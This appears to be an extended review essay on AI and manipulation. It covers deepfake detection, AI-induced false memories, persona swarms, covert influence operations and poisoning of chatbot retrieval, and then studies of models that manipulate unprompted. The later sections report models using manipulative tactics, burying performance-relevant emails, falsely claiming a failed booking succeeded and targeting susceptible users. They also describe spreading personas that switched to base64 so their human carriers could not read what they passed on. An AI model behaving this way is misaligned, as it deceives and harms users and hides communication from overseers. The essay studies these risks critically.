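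Nielsen and Osler object that the category groups patients by what their delusions are about. Someone who is sure that the neighbours are spying on him might have schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease, and these need different treatment. "Neighbour psychosis" would not be a useful diagnosis, and the same may be true of a diagnosis based on delusions about a chatbot. They also worry that the label will make people ashamed to mention a strong attachment to a chatbot, even if they have no illness. But they see some political use in the label, because it puts pressure on companies.

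The objection to a new diagnosis is persuasive, since nobody has shown that these patients share a cause, a course of illness or a response to treatment. It is a weaker argument against tracking cases, because doctors could record a chatbot's possible role the way they record side effects of medicines, without inventing a disease for each drug.

Nielsen and Osler also think that the focus on false beliefs overlooks "existential drift", in which someone could gradually lose touch with the shared world while still feeling that she shares it with somebody. We normally learn what is real partly from other people, who see the world from their own position and sometimes contradict us. A chatbot can feel like another person while mostly reflecting the user's own view. The drift need not involve psychosis or any particular delusion. The idea is plausible but hard to test, because an experiment that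 asked people to rate their agreement with a statement might not detect it.

Doctors can ask about chatbot use before these questions are settled. Au Yeung and colleagues recommend taking a "technological history" from patients with new psychosis or mania, just as doctors already ask about drugs. Doctors would ask which chatbots the patient uses and for how long, whether she talks to them at night instead of sleeping, whether she believes the chatbots are conscious, and what happens when she stops using them.

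## Synthetic media and networks of AI personas

A chatbot can mislead only the people who talk to it. Someone who wants a whole town to believe there is a fire can post a fake video of the flames, or use a few hundred fake accounts to post about smelling smoke. The two methods work well together. *What you see is not what you get anymore*, a study of AI-generated images, describes a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon that verified social media accounts shared and that briefly moved financial markets.

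### Can people still spot a fake video?

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven recent generators to make 2,420 clips of one person speaking, as in an interview or an official statement. They showed silent five-second clips, half of them fake, to about 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. The volunteers recognised 76.0% of the real clips but only 52.6% of the fakes. They caught 70 to 75% of the fakes from two older collections.

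Viewers caught 52.6% of the fake clips and labelled 24.0% of the real ones fake. Someone who labelled 24.0% of all clips fake at random would have caught only 24.0% of the fakes, so Shykula and colleagues understate the viewers' performance when they call 52.6% barely above chance. The rate varied widely by generator. Viewers caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 and 47.5% of those from Google's Veo 3.1. When Lightricks' LTX 2.3 continued a clip from a real opening frame, they caught 25.2%, so they doubted these fakes about as often as real footage.

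Even when a viewer does better than chance, most of the videos they reject can be real. Suppose Anna sees 1,000 clips, of which 100 are fake, and judges them as well as these volunteers did. She catches 53 of the fakes but also rejects 216 real clips, so about four in five of the clips she rejects are real.

Results from one year can be a poor guide to the next. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, asked 87 people to judge 36 silent clips of films, historical scenes and nature. Participants were right 60% of the time. They caught 79% of the clips that an earlier LTX model had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had made from a written description. The detection rate for the newer LTX model was 25%. Its clips showed people speaking, so the comparison with the earlier model is rough, but the drop suggests that familiar giveaways can disappear quickly.

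Sarfraz and colleagues also conclude that viewers tended to assume videos were synthetic. Their averages suggest otherwise, because viewers called slightly under half of the clips AI-made when exactly half were. Nature videos were the exception. Viewers mistook real nature footage for AI about 52% of the time, so they might well doubt real footage of a wildfire.

### Faces and voices

Still images give viewers even fewer cues. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), on synthetic evidence in court, cites a large study in several countries in which people often did no better than chance at telling synthetic images, audio and text from real ones. Some AI-generated faces look more human to people than photographs of real faces do. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, looked for the same effect in voices and did not find it.

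Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, mention a finance worker who paid $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. To measure how well people recognise AI-generated speech, they ran an online game in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgments about real speech and speech from 138 AI systems. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes, compared with 72.9% in a similar game in 2021. Accuracy on real speech fell much further, from 72.7% to 64.1%.

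Müller and Choong interpret this as growing distrust of real recordings. They may be right, but two of the three collections that supplied the real clips in 2026 did not exist in 2021, so the newer recordings may just sound stranger. The stable figure for fakes is also less reassuring because it includes fakes made by many old systems. Players caught only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services, which are the easiest for a scammer to use.

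People may perceive differences between real and synthetic speech without being able to use them to tell the two apart. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026), 47 listeners marked the parts of recordings they thought were synthetic. They did worse than chance on fully synthetic speech, yet they still rated qualities such as expressiveness differently for real and synthetic speech. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' neural responses to fake voices without improving their answers. Better training might teach people to use these differences, but players in Müller and Choong's game improved only from 67% to 71% with practice and feedback.

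### Giving people false memories

An edited photograph can change what people report remembering, whereas experimenters had to alter neurons deep in the brain to make mice fear a harmless place. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2024), 200 Americans viewed 24 pictures for two minutes and then played Pac-Man for two more. They then saw the pictures again in one of four versions. In the versions with AI edits, 12 of the 24 pictures had changed. For example, a bride might no longer be smiling, or a street might now contain a military vehicle.

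The researchers then asked about the originals. The table shows how many of the 12 relevant details each group of 50 got wrong on average.

| Second viewing | False memories out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Original pictures | 2.3 |
| AI videos made from the originals | 2.8 |
| AI-edited pictures | 3.8 |
| AI videos made from the edited pictures | 4.6 |

The edited videos doubled the number of false memories, and people were 1.19 times as confident in them as the control group was in its own. Every group saw the label "AI-enhanced image", so the label did not prevent the effect, though the experiment cannot show whether the label reduced it. Participants had seen strangers' pictures for about five seconds each. Someone's memory of her own wedding is probably harder to change, but she may also look at an edited photograph of it for years.

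A chatbot can amplify false memories with words alone. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. Some of them then answered 25 questions, five of them misleading. One was whether there was a camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. If a witness agreed that there was a camera, a "police chatbot" built on a language model also praised the answer and added that the footage might show the robbers' vehicle.

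Afterwards, people who had talked to this chatbot gave false answers about 36.4% of the misleading details. The figure was 26.8% for a chatbot that asked the same questions without commenting, 21.6% for a written survey and 10.8% for people who had seen no misleading questions. (Chan and colleagues sometimes describe 36.4% as a share of people, but it is a share of answers, or 1.8 out of five for the average person.)

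A week later, the difference due to the chatbot had shrunk from about 26 percentage points to 16. The chatbot group's rate was almost unchanged at 36.8%, but the control group's had nearly doubled to 20.4%, so the chatbot group's steady rate is not good evidence that the false memories were unusually durable. The test also can't separate a false memory from a false belief. Someone who told the researchers that the robbers had come by car might have pictured the car, or might have trusted the police chatbot, which had just confirmed it. The distinction hardly matters to a court, since the witness would give the same false evidence either way.

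The researchers had told this chatbot to agree with the witness, but sycophantic chatbots agree without being told to. If Anna asks an ordinary chatbot to help her write down what she saw last night, it could reinforce her mistakes even though nobody is trying to deceive her.

### Editing a scene while someone looks at it

Augmented-reality (AR) displays add computer graphics to the user's view, so they could change how an event looks as it happens. Glasses with clear lenses project light over the real view, so they can add a glow above the rooftops but cannot easily hide anything. A closed headset shows live video of the surroundings on screens in front of the eyes, so its software can also erase or replace things.

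To make Anna's street appear to be on fire, the software would have to track her head and work out the shape and distance of the houses. It would then draw the flames so that the chimneys hid the right parts of them, and redraw them many times a second as she moved. An AI that recognised objects could choose what to change, and could, for example, remove the smoke from a real fire. This is the closest existing technology comes to the app that adds a glow to real rooftops, though Anna could take the headset off.

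User studies have tested much simpler tricks. In *Exploring User Reactions and Mental Models Towards Perceptual Manipulation Attacks in Mixed Reality* (2023), Kaiming Cheng and colleagues at the University of Washington had 21 participants do short tasks while the display interfered with what they saw, heard or noticed around them. The attacks impaired performance, and some of the harm carried over to later tasks without an attack. Some participants invented ways to protect themselves, which occasionally backfired. The study did not measure whether anyone came away with a false belief about the world. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite evidence that people sometimes confuse what happened in virtual reality with what really happened, so taking off the headset might not undo such a belief.

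### Labels, detectors and the cost of doubt

The EU's AI Act requires people who use AI to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested how much such a disclosure helps. In the second experiment, 275 Americans watched a fictional official, John Carter, apparently admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Some saw a deepfake and others a real recording of an actor. Before watching, they received no warning, a general reminder that deepfakes exist, or a specific warning that this video was a deepfake. The table gives the percentage who judged Carter guilty because of the video.

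| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 86.5 | 62.5 | 47.1 |
| Real recording | 89.7 | 82.1 | 65.8 |

When background noise covered the confession, only 10.4% judged Carter guilty for that reason. The specific warning therefore removed about half of the deepfake's influence. Across three experiments, roughly half of the people who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it. The fictional setting may explain part of this, because participants knew nothing else about Carter and may have assumed that the story's author meant him to be guilty. Outside a laboratory, people would usually have other evidence.

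The bottom row shows a different danger, in which a false warning made people less likely to believe a genuine confession. Once everyone knows that convincing fakes exist, guilty people can dismiss real evidence against them as fake, which researchers call the liar's dividend. The general warning reduced belief in Carter's guilt without making anyone more likely to identify the deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against using such warnings, and their results support this recommendation.

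Software could decide which videos need a specific warning, but detectors have trouble with fakes from generators that were not in their training data. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors trained on older face-swapping videos. Each detector's score was the chance that it would rate a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so guessing would score 50%. One detector fell from 94.3% on an older collection to 49.8% on the new one, where the best detector scored only 69.7%. Retraining the strongest detector on clips from a single newer generator raised its score to at least 93% on three commercial generators that were not in its training data. But retraining it on clips from a different generator lowered its average score, so developers will have to keep updating detectors and checking that the updates help.

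Software can detect some synthetic media that people miss. The LTX clips that viewers could not distinguish from real footage were among the easier ones for some detectors to identify. Müller and Choong's voice detector was right 94.5% of the time, though it was less accurate on some of the newest kinds of synthetic speech.

Another defence is to attach evidence of origin to a file when it is created. Veo 3, for example, embeds an invisible watermark called SynthID in its videos. Watermarks help only if a generator's makers cooperate, and anyone can run an open-source generator that doesn't add one. A camera can instead sign genuine footage with a cryptographic key, so that others can later check whether anyone has altered it. Signatures would help most in court or in a newsroom, where someone has time to check them. They would help Anna less if her neighbour filmed a real fire on an old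 phone that can't sign footage, because she might distrust a true warning.

### How a fleet of personas would work

A forged video changes what people think they have seen, while a network of AI personas can mislead them about what everyone else has seen. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) gives the fullest account of this danger. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to responses as they come, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. A swarm influences people without their noticing and links only the AI agents, whereas a hive mind in fiction links its victims.

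Suppose an operator wants Anna's town to believe that the council is hiding a series of arson attacks. The agents first create a few hundred fake residents, each with a face, a job and a history of harmless posts about parking and football. They map the town's online groups, find out which ones already distrust the council, and join them. One persona posts in a parents' group about fears for the school, while another asks the council's opponents who profits from the insurance.

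The agents then track which posts draw replies. If posts about insurance do and posts about the school do not, more personas start asking about insurance, each in different words and at different hours. Older botnets were often detected because they posted identical text at the same moment. The personas also like one another's posts, so the platform's ranking system shows them to more people. Anna sees a teacher, a retired electrician and a young father apparently reach the same conclusion separately.

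### Evidence and forecast

Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that their account of the harm to democracy is conditional. Most of their evidence concerns the separate parts of a swarm. Language models can write falsehoods that people rate as more human-like than those written by humans, and chatbots have changed beliefs in one-to-one experiments. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States.

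Much of the rest is forecast. One operator could run thousands of personas, which might run millions of small experiments to find the most effective messages. Over time they might change a community's language and sense of identity, harass critics out of public life, or weaken trust in elections until voters accepted emergency rule. These claims come with no example of a swarm doing any of this. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026) says that the components are emerging but that nobody has yet proved that fully autonomous swarms are widely deployed. It also notes that a large volume of AI-written political material is not in itself a swarm, because the agents must coordinate.

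The best measurement in the *Science* paper comes from a campaign run by people, which Russia's Internet Research Agency conducted on Twitter in 2016. 1% of users saw 70% of the campaign's content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI removes the limits of cost and speed that held such operations back. But if most users never saw the posts, making them cheaper would not necessarily help. An AI swarm would have to be better at getting into the groups where people talk, and the forecast has the least evidence for this part.

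### Are several agents more persuasive than one?

A fabricated consensus is useful only if people are swayed by how many others seem to hold a view, as well as by the arguments. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song et al., 2024) tested this by having participants discuss social issues with either one AI agent or several, while keeping the content of the conversation the same. People felt more pressure to agree with several agents, and their opinions moved further towards the agents' position.

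This separates the effect of numbers from the effect of volume, which explained most of the AI's advantage over champion debaters. The participants knew they were talking to machines, and copies of the same model are hardly independent, so the extra agents should have added almost no evidence. Personas that pass for human might have a stronger effect. But the participants had to stay for the discussion, while a user who feels outnumbered online can close the page.

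Older research suggests that this kind of pressure weakens when even one other person breaks from the group. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say which of several lines matched another in length, after a group of his assistants had unanimously given the wrong answer. His subjects went along with the group about a third of the time. When one other person gave the right answer, they went along only about a quarter as often. If this holds online, one real neighbour who posts a photograph of the undamaged street could greatly weaken a swarm's influence, so the swarm would have to silence every resident who contradicts it or bury their posts.

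### The covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI personas on people who did not know they were in an experiment. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers' accounts posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The personas included a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers first used a second model to guess the user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts.

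According to the researchers' draft paper, the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments. That is impressive outside a laboratory, but the average Reddit comment is not a high standard, since many people reply in only a line or two. The forum's users had also asked for counterarguments, so they were unusually willing to be persuaded. Each persona commented in its own thread, so the experiment tested whether AI accounts can enter a community and win people over, but not whether they can fake a consensus.

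The moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and nobody had agreed to take part. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company would make legal demands. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter ethical review. The team decided not to publish.

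The researchers argued that the question was important enough to justify what they had done, and that asking for consent would have spoiled the test. This argument has some merit, because people who know about an experiment may read more suspiciously. But a user who changed her view after reading a supposed rape survivor's story had responded to a lie about who wrote it, however good the argument was. Kalla's eight-week study of covert persuasion shows that researchers can study hidden influence on people who have joined an experiment. The Zurich affair probably also made such research harder, since platforms and ethics committees can now cite it as a bad example.

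### Two operations that got attention

Until recently, OpenAI's reports on covert influence campaigns mostly described failures, as Tadepalli pointed out. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described a campaign from China against American data centres and found no evidence that it had meaningfully spread beyond its own accounts.

OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* on 8 October. The company rated a Russian operation 5 and an Iranian one 4 on its six-point scale, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*.

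The Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank in Latin America, through an invented leader called Mia Clark. They mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation, but they also meddled in local disputes. During protests in Bolivia in May, they released a fake recording in which an employee of the state water company said the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny this. In another fake recording, Ukraine's consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians.

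The Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and offered their articles about the war between the United States and Iran to real publications. Around a dozen outlets published or republished almost 100 of the articles. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that one outlet had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook. That figure is more an upper limit on the audience than a count of readers, and Johnson says the articles often drew few comments or reactions. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone liked or answered.

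These ratings measure how far a message travelled, not how many people believed it. The Bolivian government's denial shows that officials took the rumour seriously, but may also have stopped people from believing it.

Neither operation was a swarm. According to Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russians used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, write scripts for the recordings and report to their bosses. But real employees in Latin America, who apparently did not know whom they worked for, wrote much of the think tank's research. OpenAI thought the operations closely resembled those of "the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

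In 2024 Ben Nimmo, who investigates such campaigns for OpenAI, said that AI helps produce more material but doesn't help with the main problem of getting it in front of people credibly (Michigan Public, 2024). The two successful operations solved that problem the old-fashioned way, by borrowing the credibility of honest researchers and working editors. The mass-produced comments, which most resembled a swarm, failed. A Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August likewise promoted a self-described "expert community" (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026).

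### Planting material for chatbots to find

A propagandist can also target the chatbots that people ask about the news. Many chatbots turn a user's question into a web search, copy passages from the pages they find into the model's input, and have the model write an answer from them. Anyone who gets a page into those search results can influence the answer without changing the model. The man behind the Ballot Brief did this with questions about American elections.

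*AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) describes a test of the same method in foreign propaganda. Carl Miller's team at the British think tank Demos examined how five leading models handled claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian operation under sanctions. Of 3,000 answers, 16.6% served the operation's aim, and another 30.9% discussed its claims without warning that the source was under sanctions or illegitimate. The test focused on one operation's material, so these figures do not measure how often chatbots repeat propaganda when answering ordinary questions.

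The answers cited the operation's content through 437 different links, spread over sites that supported one another. A model that treats agreement between sources as a sign of truth can therefore count one author as many. Anna makes the same mistake with five posts by one person, but here the chatbot makes it first and then gives her a single confident answer that doesn't show the apparent crowd behind it.

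Planted material can also get into a model's training data, where it would be harder to remove. Schroeder and colleagues suspect this is the purpose of the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of sites that are awkward to read and have few human visitors. The network's design is good evidence of its operators' intent, but not of how much any model has learned from the sites. Retrieval is probably the more urgent problem, because a new page can affect answers within days. It may also be easier to fix, since a company can block a bad source without retraining its model.

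### Finding the fakes among real people

Platforms usually look for coordination by searching for accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be a coincidence, so nobody has to decide what is true. But varied personas would leave fewer such patterns, and real people sometimes behave alike. If there were a real fire in the next street, hundreds of Anna's neighbours would post about it within minutes, and a detector strict enough to catch a careful swarm might silence them. Reddit said it had detected many of the Zurich accounts, but the experiment still ran for months.

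Account verification would make personas more expensive. Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting people prove that they are human while still posting anonymously, repeating the check from time to time, or charging a small fee. At $1 a month, a user with one account would pay $12 a year, while the operator of 10,000 personas would pay $120,000. That might stop a local swindler but would not stop a government. The researchers admit that millions of people have no identity documents, that biometric checks threaten privacy, and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. Dissidents would also have good reason to fear a register linking accounts to real people.

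Checking that users are human would have done little against the Russian operation, whose employees were real people. Editors could have caught the Iranian one more easily by insisting on meeting new contributors or checking their past work. Platforms may also be reluctant to act, because fake accounts inflate the activity figures that their advertising revenue depends on.

Exposing fake personas can also do harm. Schroeder and colleagues warn that some operators may welcome exposure, because people who learn that many accounts are fake may stop trusting the real ones, and anyone can dismiss a critic as a bot. People might then retreat to private groups and news outlets they already know. That would protect Anna from invented neighbours, but she might never see a stranger's true warning about a fire.

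## Whether AI systems manipulate people without being told to

In nearly all the persuasion experiments and influence campaigns, somebody had decided what people should believe. AI systems might also manipulate people when nobody has asked them to. Suppose a chatbot exaggerates the danger of fires until Anna buys an expensive smoke alarm. The manufacturer may have told the chatbot to frighten customers. Or it may have told the chatbot only to sell alarms, and the chatbot exaggerated the danger because that sold more of them. Or nobody may have mentioned alarms, but training had rewarded the model for replies that users rated highly, and anxious users gave high ratings to replies that fed their fears. A company can delete an instruction or change a goal, but it would find a habit from training harder to remove and might not know the habit was there.

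### Google DeepMind's study

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study directly comparing a model told to manipulate people with one only given a goal. They ran nine experiments on the company's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people (3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India). Each country had one experiment each on public policy, finance and health.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read flip cards with one-sided arguments. Another third chatted with Gemini for at least five exchanges. The researchers gave the model a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy, and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. They call this non-explicit steering. For the remaining third, they used explicit steering, also telling Gemini to use particular manipulative tactics.

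Afterwards, participants gave their view again and could act on it. In the policy experiments, which covered topics such as police use of facial recognition, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about $3. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a small bonus on their choice. In the health experiments, they compared two food supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

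The study measured propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, separately from efficacy, which is how far people's beliefs or actions change as a result. To measure propensity, the researchers had another language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, blaming an out-group, and making people doubt their own perception. Gemini used at least one of these tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to use them, and in 8.8% when given only the goal.

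The model had a side to argue for in the conversations that produced the 8.8% figure, so that figure doesn't measure wholly spontaneous manipulation. A closer measure comes from extra conversations with simulated users, in which Gemini used a manipulative tactic in 1.9% of replies when told simply to help the user decide. The rate was 22.3% when it had a covert goal and 64.5% when it was explicitly instructed to manipulate. Most of the unrequested manipulation therefore seems to have come from giving the model an outcome to argue for. The exact rates are uncertain because the model that counted the tactics was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but agreed with human readers on only 57% of borderline ones.

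Efficacy followed a different pattern. The table shows the percentage of people who switched sides after initially opposing the position that the cards or the model supported. The percentages come from the study's counts and odds ratios.

| Domain | Flip cards | Gemini with a covert goal | Gemini told to use tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Finance | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Health | 46 | 41 | 55 |

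Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios. In finance, 327 people switched after talking to the explicitly steered model and 175 did not, while after reading the cards 153 switched and 282 did not:

odds ratio = (327 ÷ 175) ÷ (153 ÷ 282) ≈ 3.44

Some people also acted differently. About 40% signed the petition after talking to either version of Gemini, compared with 34% after reading the cards, and around 60% staked their bonus, compared with 52%. The researchers found no reliable effect on donations or on anything people did about the supplements.

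On health, Gemini did no better than the cards when given only a covert goal. Among people who already leaned towards the promoted supplement or had no preference, it was significantly less likely than the cards to strengthen their view. The health cards quoted supposed focus-group reviews, which people may have found unusually convincing, and participants rated the chatbot as repetitive and less knowledgeable on this topic. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's safety training on health made it less engaging to talk to. The finance cards were weak, which probably makes the AI look stronger on that topic.

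Results also varied by country. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed significantly from each other in 5 of 12. Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action on health and policy topics, even though their beliefs strengthened less. A developer that tested a model only on British voters would learn little about its effect on Indian investors.

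### Why more tactics did not change more minds

In the policy experiments, explicit instructions more than tripled Gemini's use of manipulative tactics, but the versions with and without those instructions did not differ significantly in their effects on beliefs or behaviour. Across all three domains, the two versions differed significantly on only 3 of 12 measures, two of them in health.

One likely reason is that both versions could draw on the same facts and arguments. If persuasion depends mostly on the number of claims, as the contest between AI and champion debaters suggests, adding an appeal to guilt may not help much.

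Some tactics may also make people harder to persuade. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while blaming an out-group and raising doubts about other people or institutions were associated with more. No tactic was reliably associated with people's behavior. But the researchers did not assign individual tactics at random, so the model may have used guilt mainly with people who were already resisting. Errors in counting the tactics would also make any real relationship look weaker.

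A second experiment, *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap. In it, 1,035 people in the UK and US asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, for instance on loneliness or investing. Some versions of the chatbot had a hidden incentive, such as making the user dependent on it or promoting paid products. The researchers then ran existing manipulation detectors on the conversations. One detector's judgment of whether a conversation contained any manipulative strategy was almost uncorrelated with how far the person's belief moved (about −0.02). A general rating of persuasiveness had a higher correlation, 0.137, but that accounts for only about 2% of the variation in belief change. Language models' direct predictions of the change reached correlations of 0.3 to 0.5, though they consistently underestimated its size.

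A company that monitors its chatbot for guilt trips and scare stories could therefore miss the conversations that change people's minds most. It would still have a reason to look for these tactics if, like Akbulut and colleagues, it considers attempted manipulation a harm in itself.

### Tasks that reward dishonesty

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested when having a goal leads AI models to manipulate. They put six models through 13,590 simulated scenarios in six settings, varying what the instructions allowed, how much the model stood to gain or lose, and how useful manipulation would be. The targets were scripts or other AI systems, so the experiment measured only how prone the models were to manipulate.

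In the bargaining game, two agents divided 100 tokens in proportion to how much each said it valued them. If the true values are 10 and 90 and both agents report honestly, the agent with the lower value gets 10 tokens, but it gets 50 if it claims 90. Penalties for overstatement reduced lying in this game more than anything else did, except in a version of Llama, the one model without a reasoning stage, which barely responded to them. In a sales task, a scripted buyer asked five factual questions about a product. Whether the product had defects mattered most, since honest answers about a good product do not hurt the seller.

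The sixth setting was closer to an ordinary office job. The model sorted 20 emails for a product manager. Its hidden instructions stated that messages on a certain topic, such as billing complaints, would count against its performance. When the instructions also permitted manipulation, four of the six models buried these messages considerably more often than other messages, while Claude almost never buried them.

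How much a model manipulated in one setting did not predict how much it manipulated in another. Zaman and colleagues ranked six models by manipulation in each of the first five settings. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. The model that manipulated most in a debate manipulated least in sales. Six models are too few for any single comparison to mean much, and the rankings come from runs in which the instructions explicitly allowed manipulation. Still, the results don't support the idea that each model has a fixed level of dishonesty that one test could measure.

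### How approval can teach a model to pick its targets

Sycophancy shows that training on human ratings can teach a chatbot to please people. More worryingly, it might also learn which people are pleased by responses that harm them.

Suppose 1,000 users tell a chatbot that they are tempted to take drugs again. Of these, 980 will approve of the reply only if it discourages them, and the other 20 only if it encourages them. A model that discourages everyone receives 980 approvals, but one that can identify the 20 and encourages only them receives all 1,000. Training for approval therefore pushes the model towards encouraging those 20 users to take drugs, even though no developer wanted this and the average user sees nothing wrong.

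Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that a model can learn to manipulate users without being told to. They had a small, mostly well-behaved Llama model talk to simulated users who rated it thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and repeatedly trained it towards the replies that won approval. When only 2% of the users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and give it to them, while treating everyone else properly. The descriptions usually hinted that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the targeting also appeared without that hint.

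This model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved its test scores but barely reduced the harm in such conversations, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. In another task, the model learned to claim that it had booked a flight when the booking had failed. When the researchers used a second AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model stopped lying but began to discourage people from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

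The model's written reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning does not reliably show how a model reached its answer, so this is weak evidence about whether the model had any intention, and its training explains the behaviour even if it had none.

Tests on slightly newer models found smaller effects. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, from the Qwen and Llama families, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Each model wrote two messages, 20 simulated people chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. Harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, despite instructions to stay truthful. In the worst case, disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6%, but only from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. Disinformation in Llama's posts fell, from 7.8%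 to as low as 5.5%. Real people chose the trained Llama model's product descriptions 56.2% of the time.

The main weakness of both experiments is that the users were simulated, so the researchers decided what would win their approval. *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic's study of 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, suggests that the incentive also exists outside simulations. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them, including ones where Claude scripted personal messages that people seemed to send word for word. Such conversations also became more common over time. A company that trained on these ratings without filtering them would reward the wrong behaviour, but the study does not show that any company has done so. The two training experiments also do not show that a leading commercial model has learned to single out susceptible users.

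### Advertising and time spent

Many companies want their chatbots to sell things. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026), an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and a data scientist, reports that Perplexity, Microsoft, Google and Amazon had put advertisements in their AI products by January 2026. OpenAI, whose chief executive had once called the combination of advertising and AI "unsettling", had just announced that it would test advertisements in the free version of ChatGPT.

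The essay treats paid influence within a chatbot's answer as a greater concern than a labelled advertisement beside it, which is easy to recognise. If Anna asks which smoke alarm to buy, the chatbot can address her worries, and she cannot easily tell whether it recommends a brand because it suits her or because the maker pays for each mention. It could favour that brand just by leaving out a cheaper alarm.

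A company could get manipulative behaviour from an AI system without asking for it. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which AI systems given only a hidden objective moved people towards harmful financial and emotional choices nearly as well as those given explicit psychological strategies. If a company trained its model to increase sales or the time users spend with it, the model might find tactics that nobody at the company had thought of. One might be encouraging emotional attachment, since romantic messages were associated with longer conversations in the chat logs of delusional users.

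All this describes an incentive, and the essay gives no confirmed case of a chatbot secretly favouring an advertiser. It says many ChatGPT users think they have seen paid placements, but their suspicion is poor evidence. Companies that sell subscriptions also have a reason to avoid this, because customers will leave if they stop trusting the advice they pay for. The essay recommends that governments require companies to disclose paid endorsements, which seems modest and sensible whether or not manipulation has begun.

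### Personas that spread through their users

The closest real parallel to a machine mind spreading through people is a set of chatbot characters that users copied from one conversation to another. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) looked through hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts and found a recurring pattern. A user, usually of GPT-4o, reported that the chatbot had "awakened" as a conscious being with a name, then began posting on its behalf. Over some months, posts written mostly by the AI replaced posts about the user's earlier interests.

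Many of these texts helped to produce more such personas. "Seeds" were prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. "Spores" stored the details of a particular persona so that a user could recreate it later, sometimes on another company's model. Manifestos set out a vague mystical doctrine about spirals, recursion and consciousness, which Lopez calls Spiralism. The stated purpose of many was to get the doctrine into the training data of future models. Some users also carried messages between two personas. In one exchange the personas switched to base64, an encoding most people cannot read, so the users presumably no longer knew what they were passing on.

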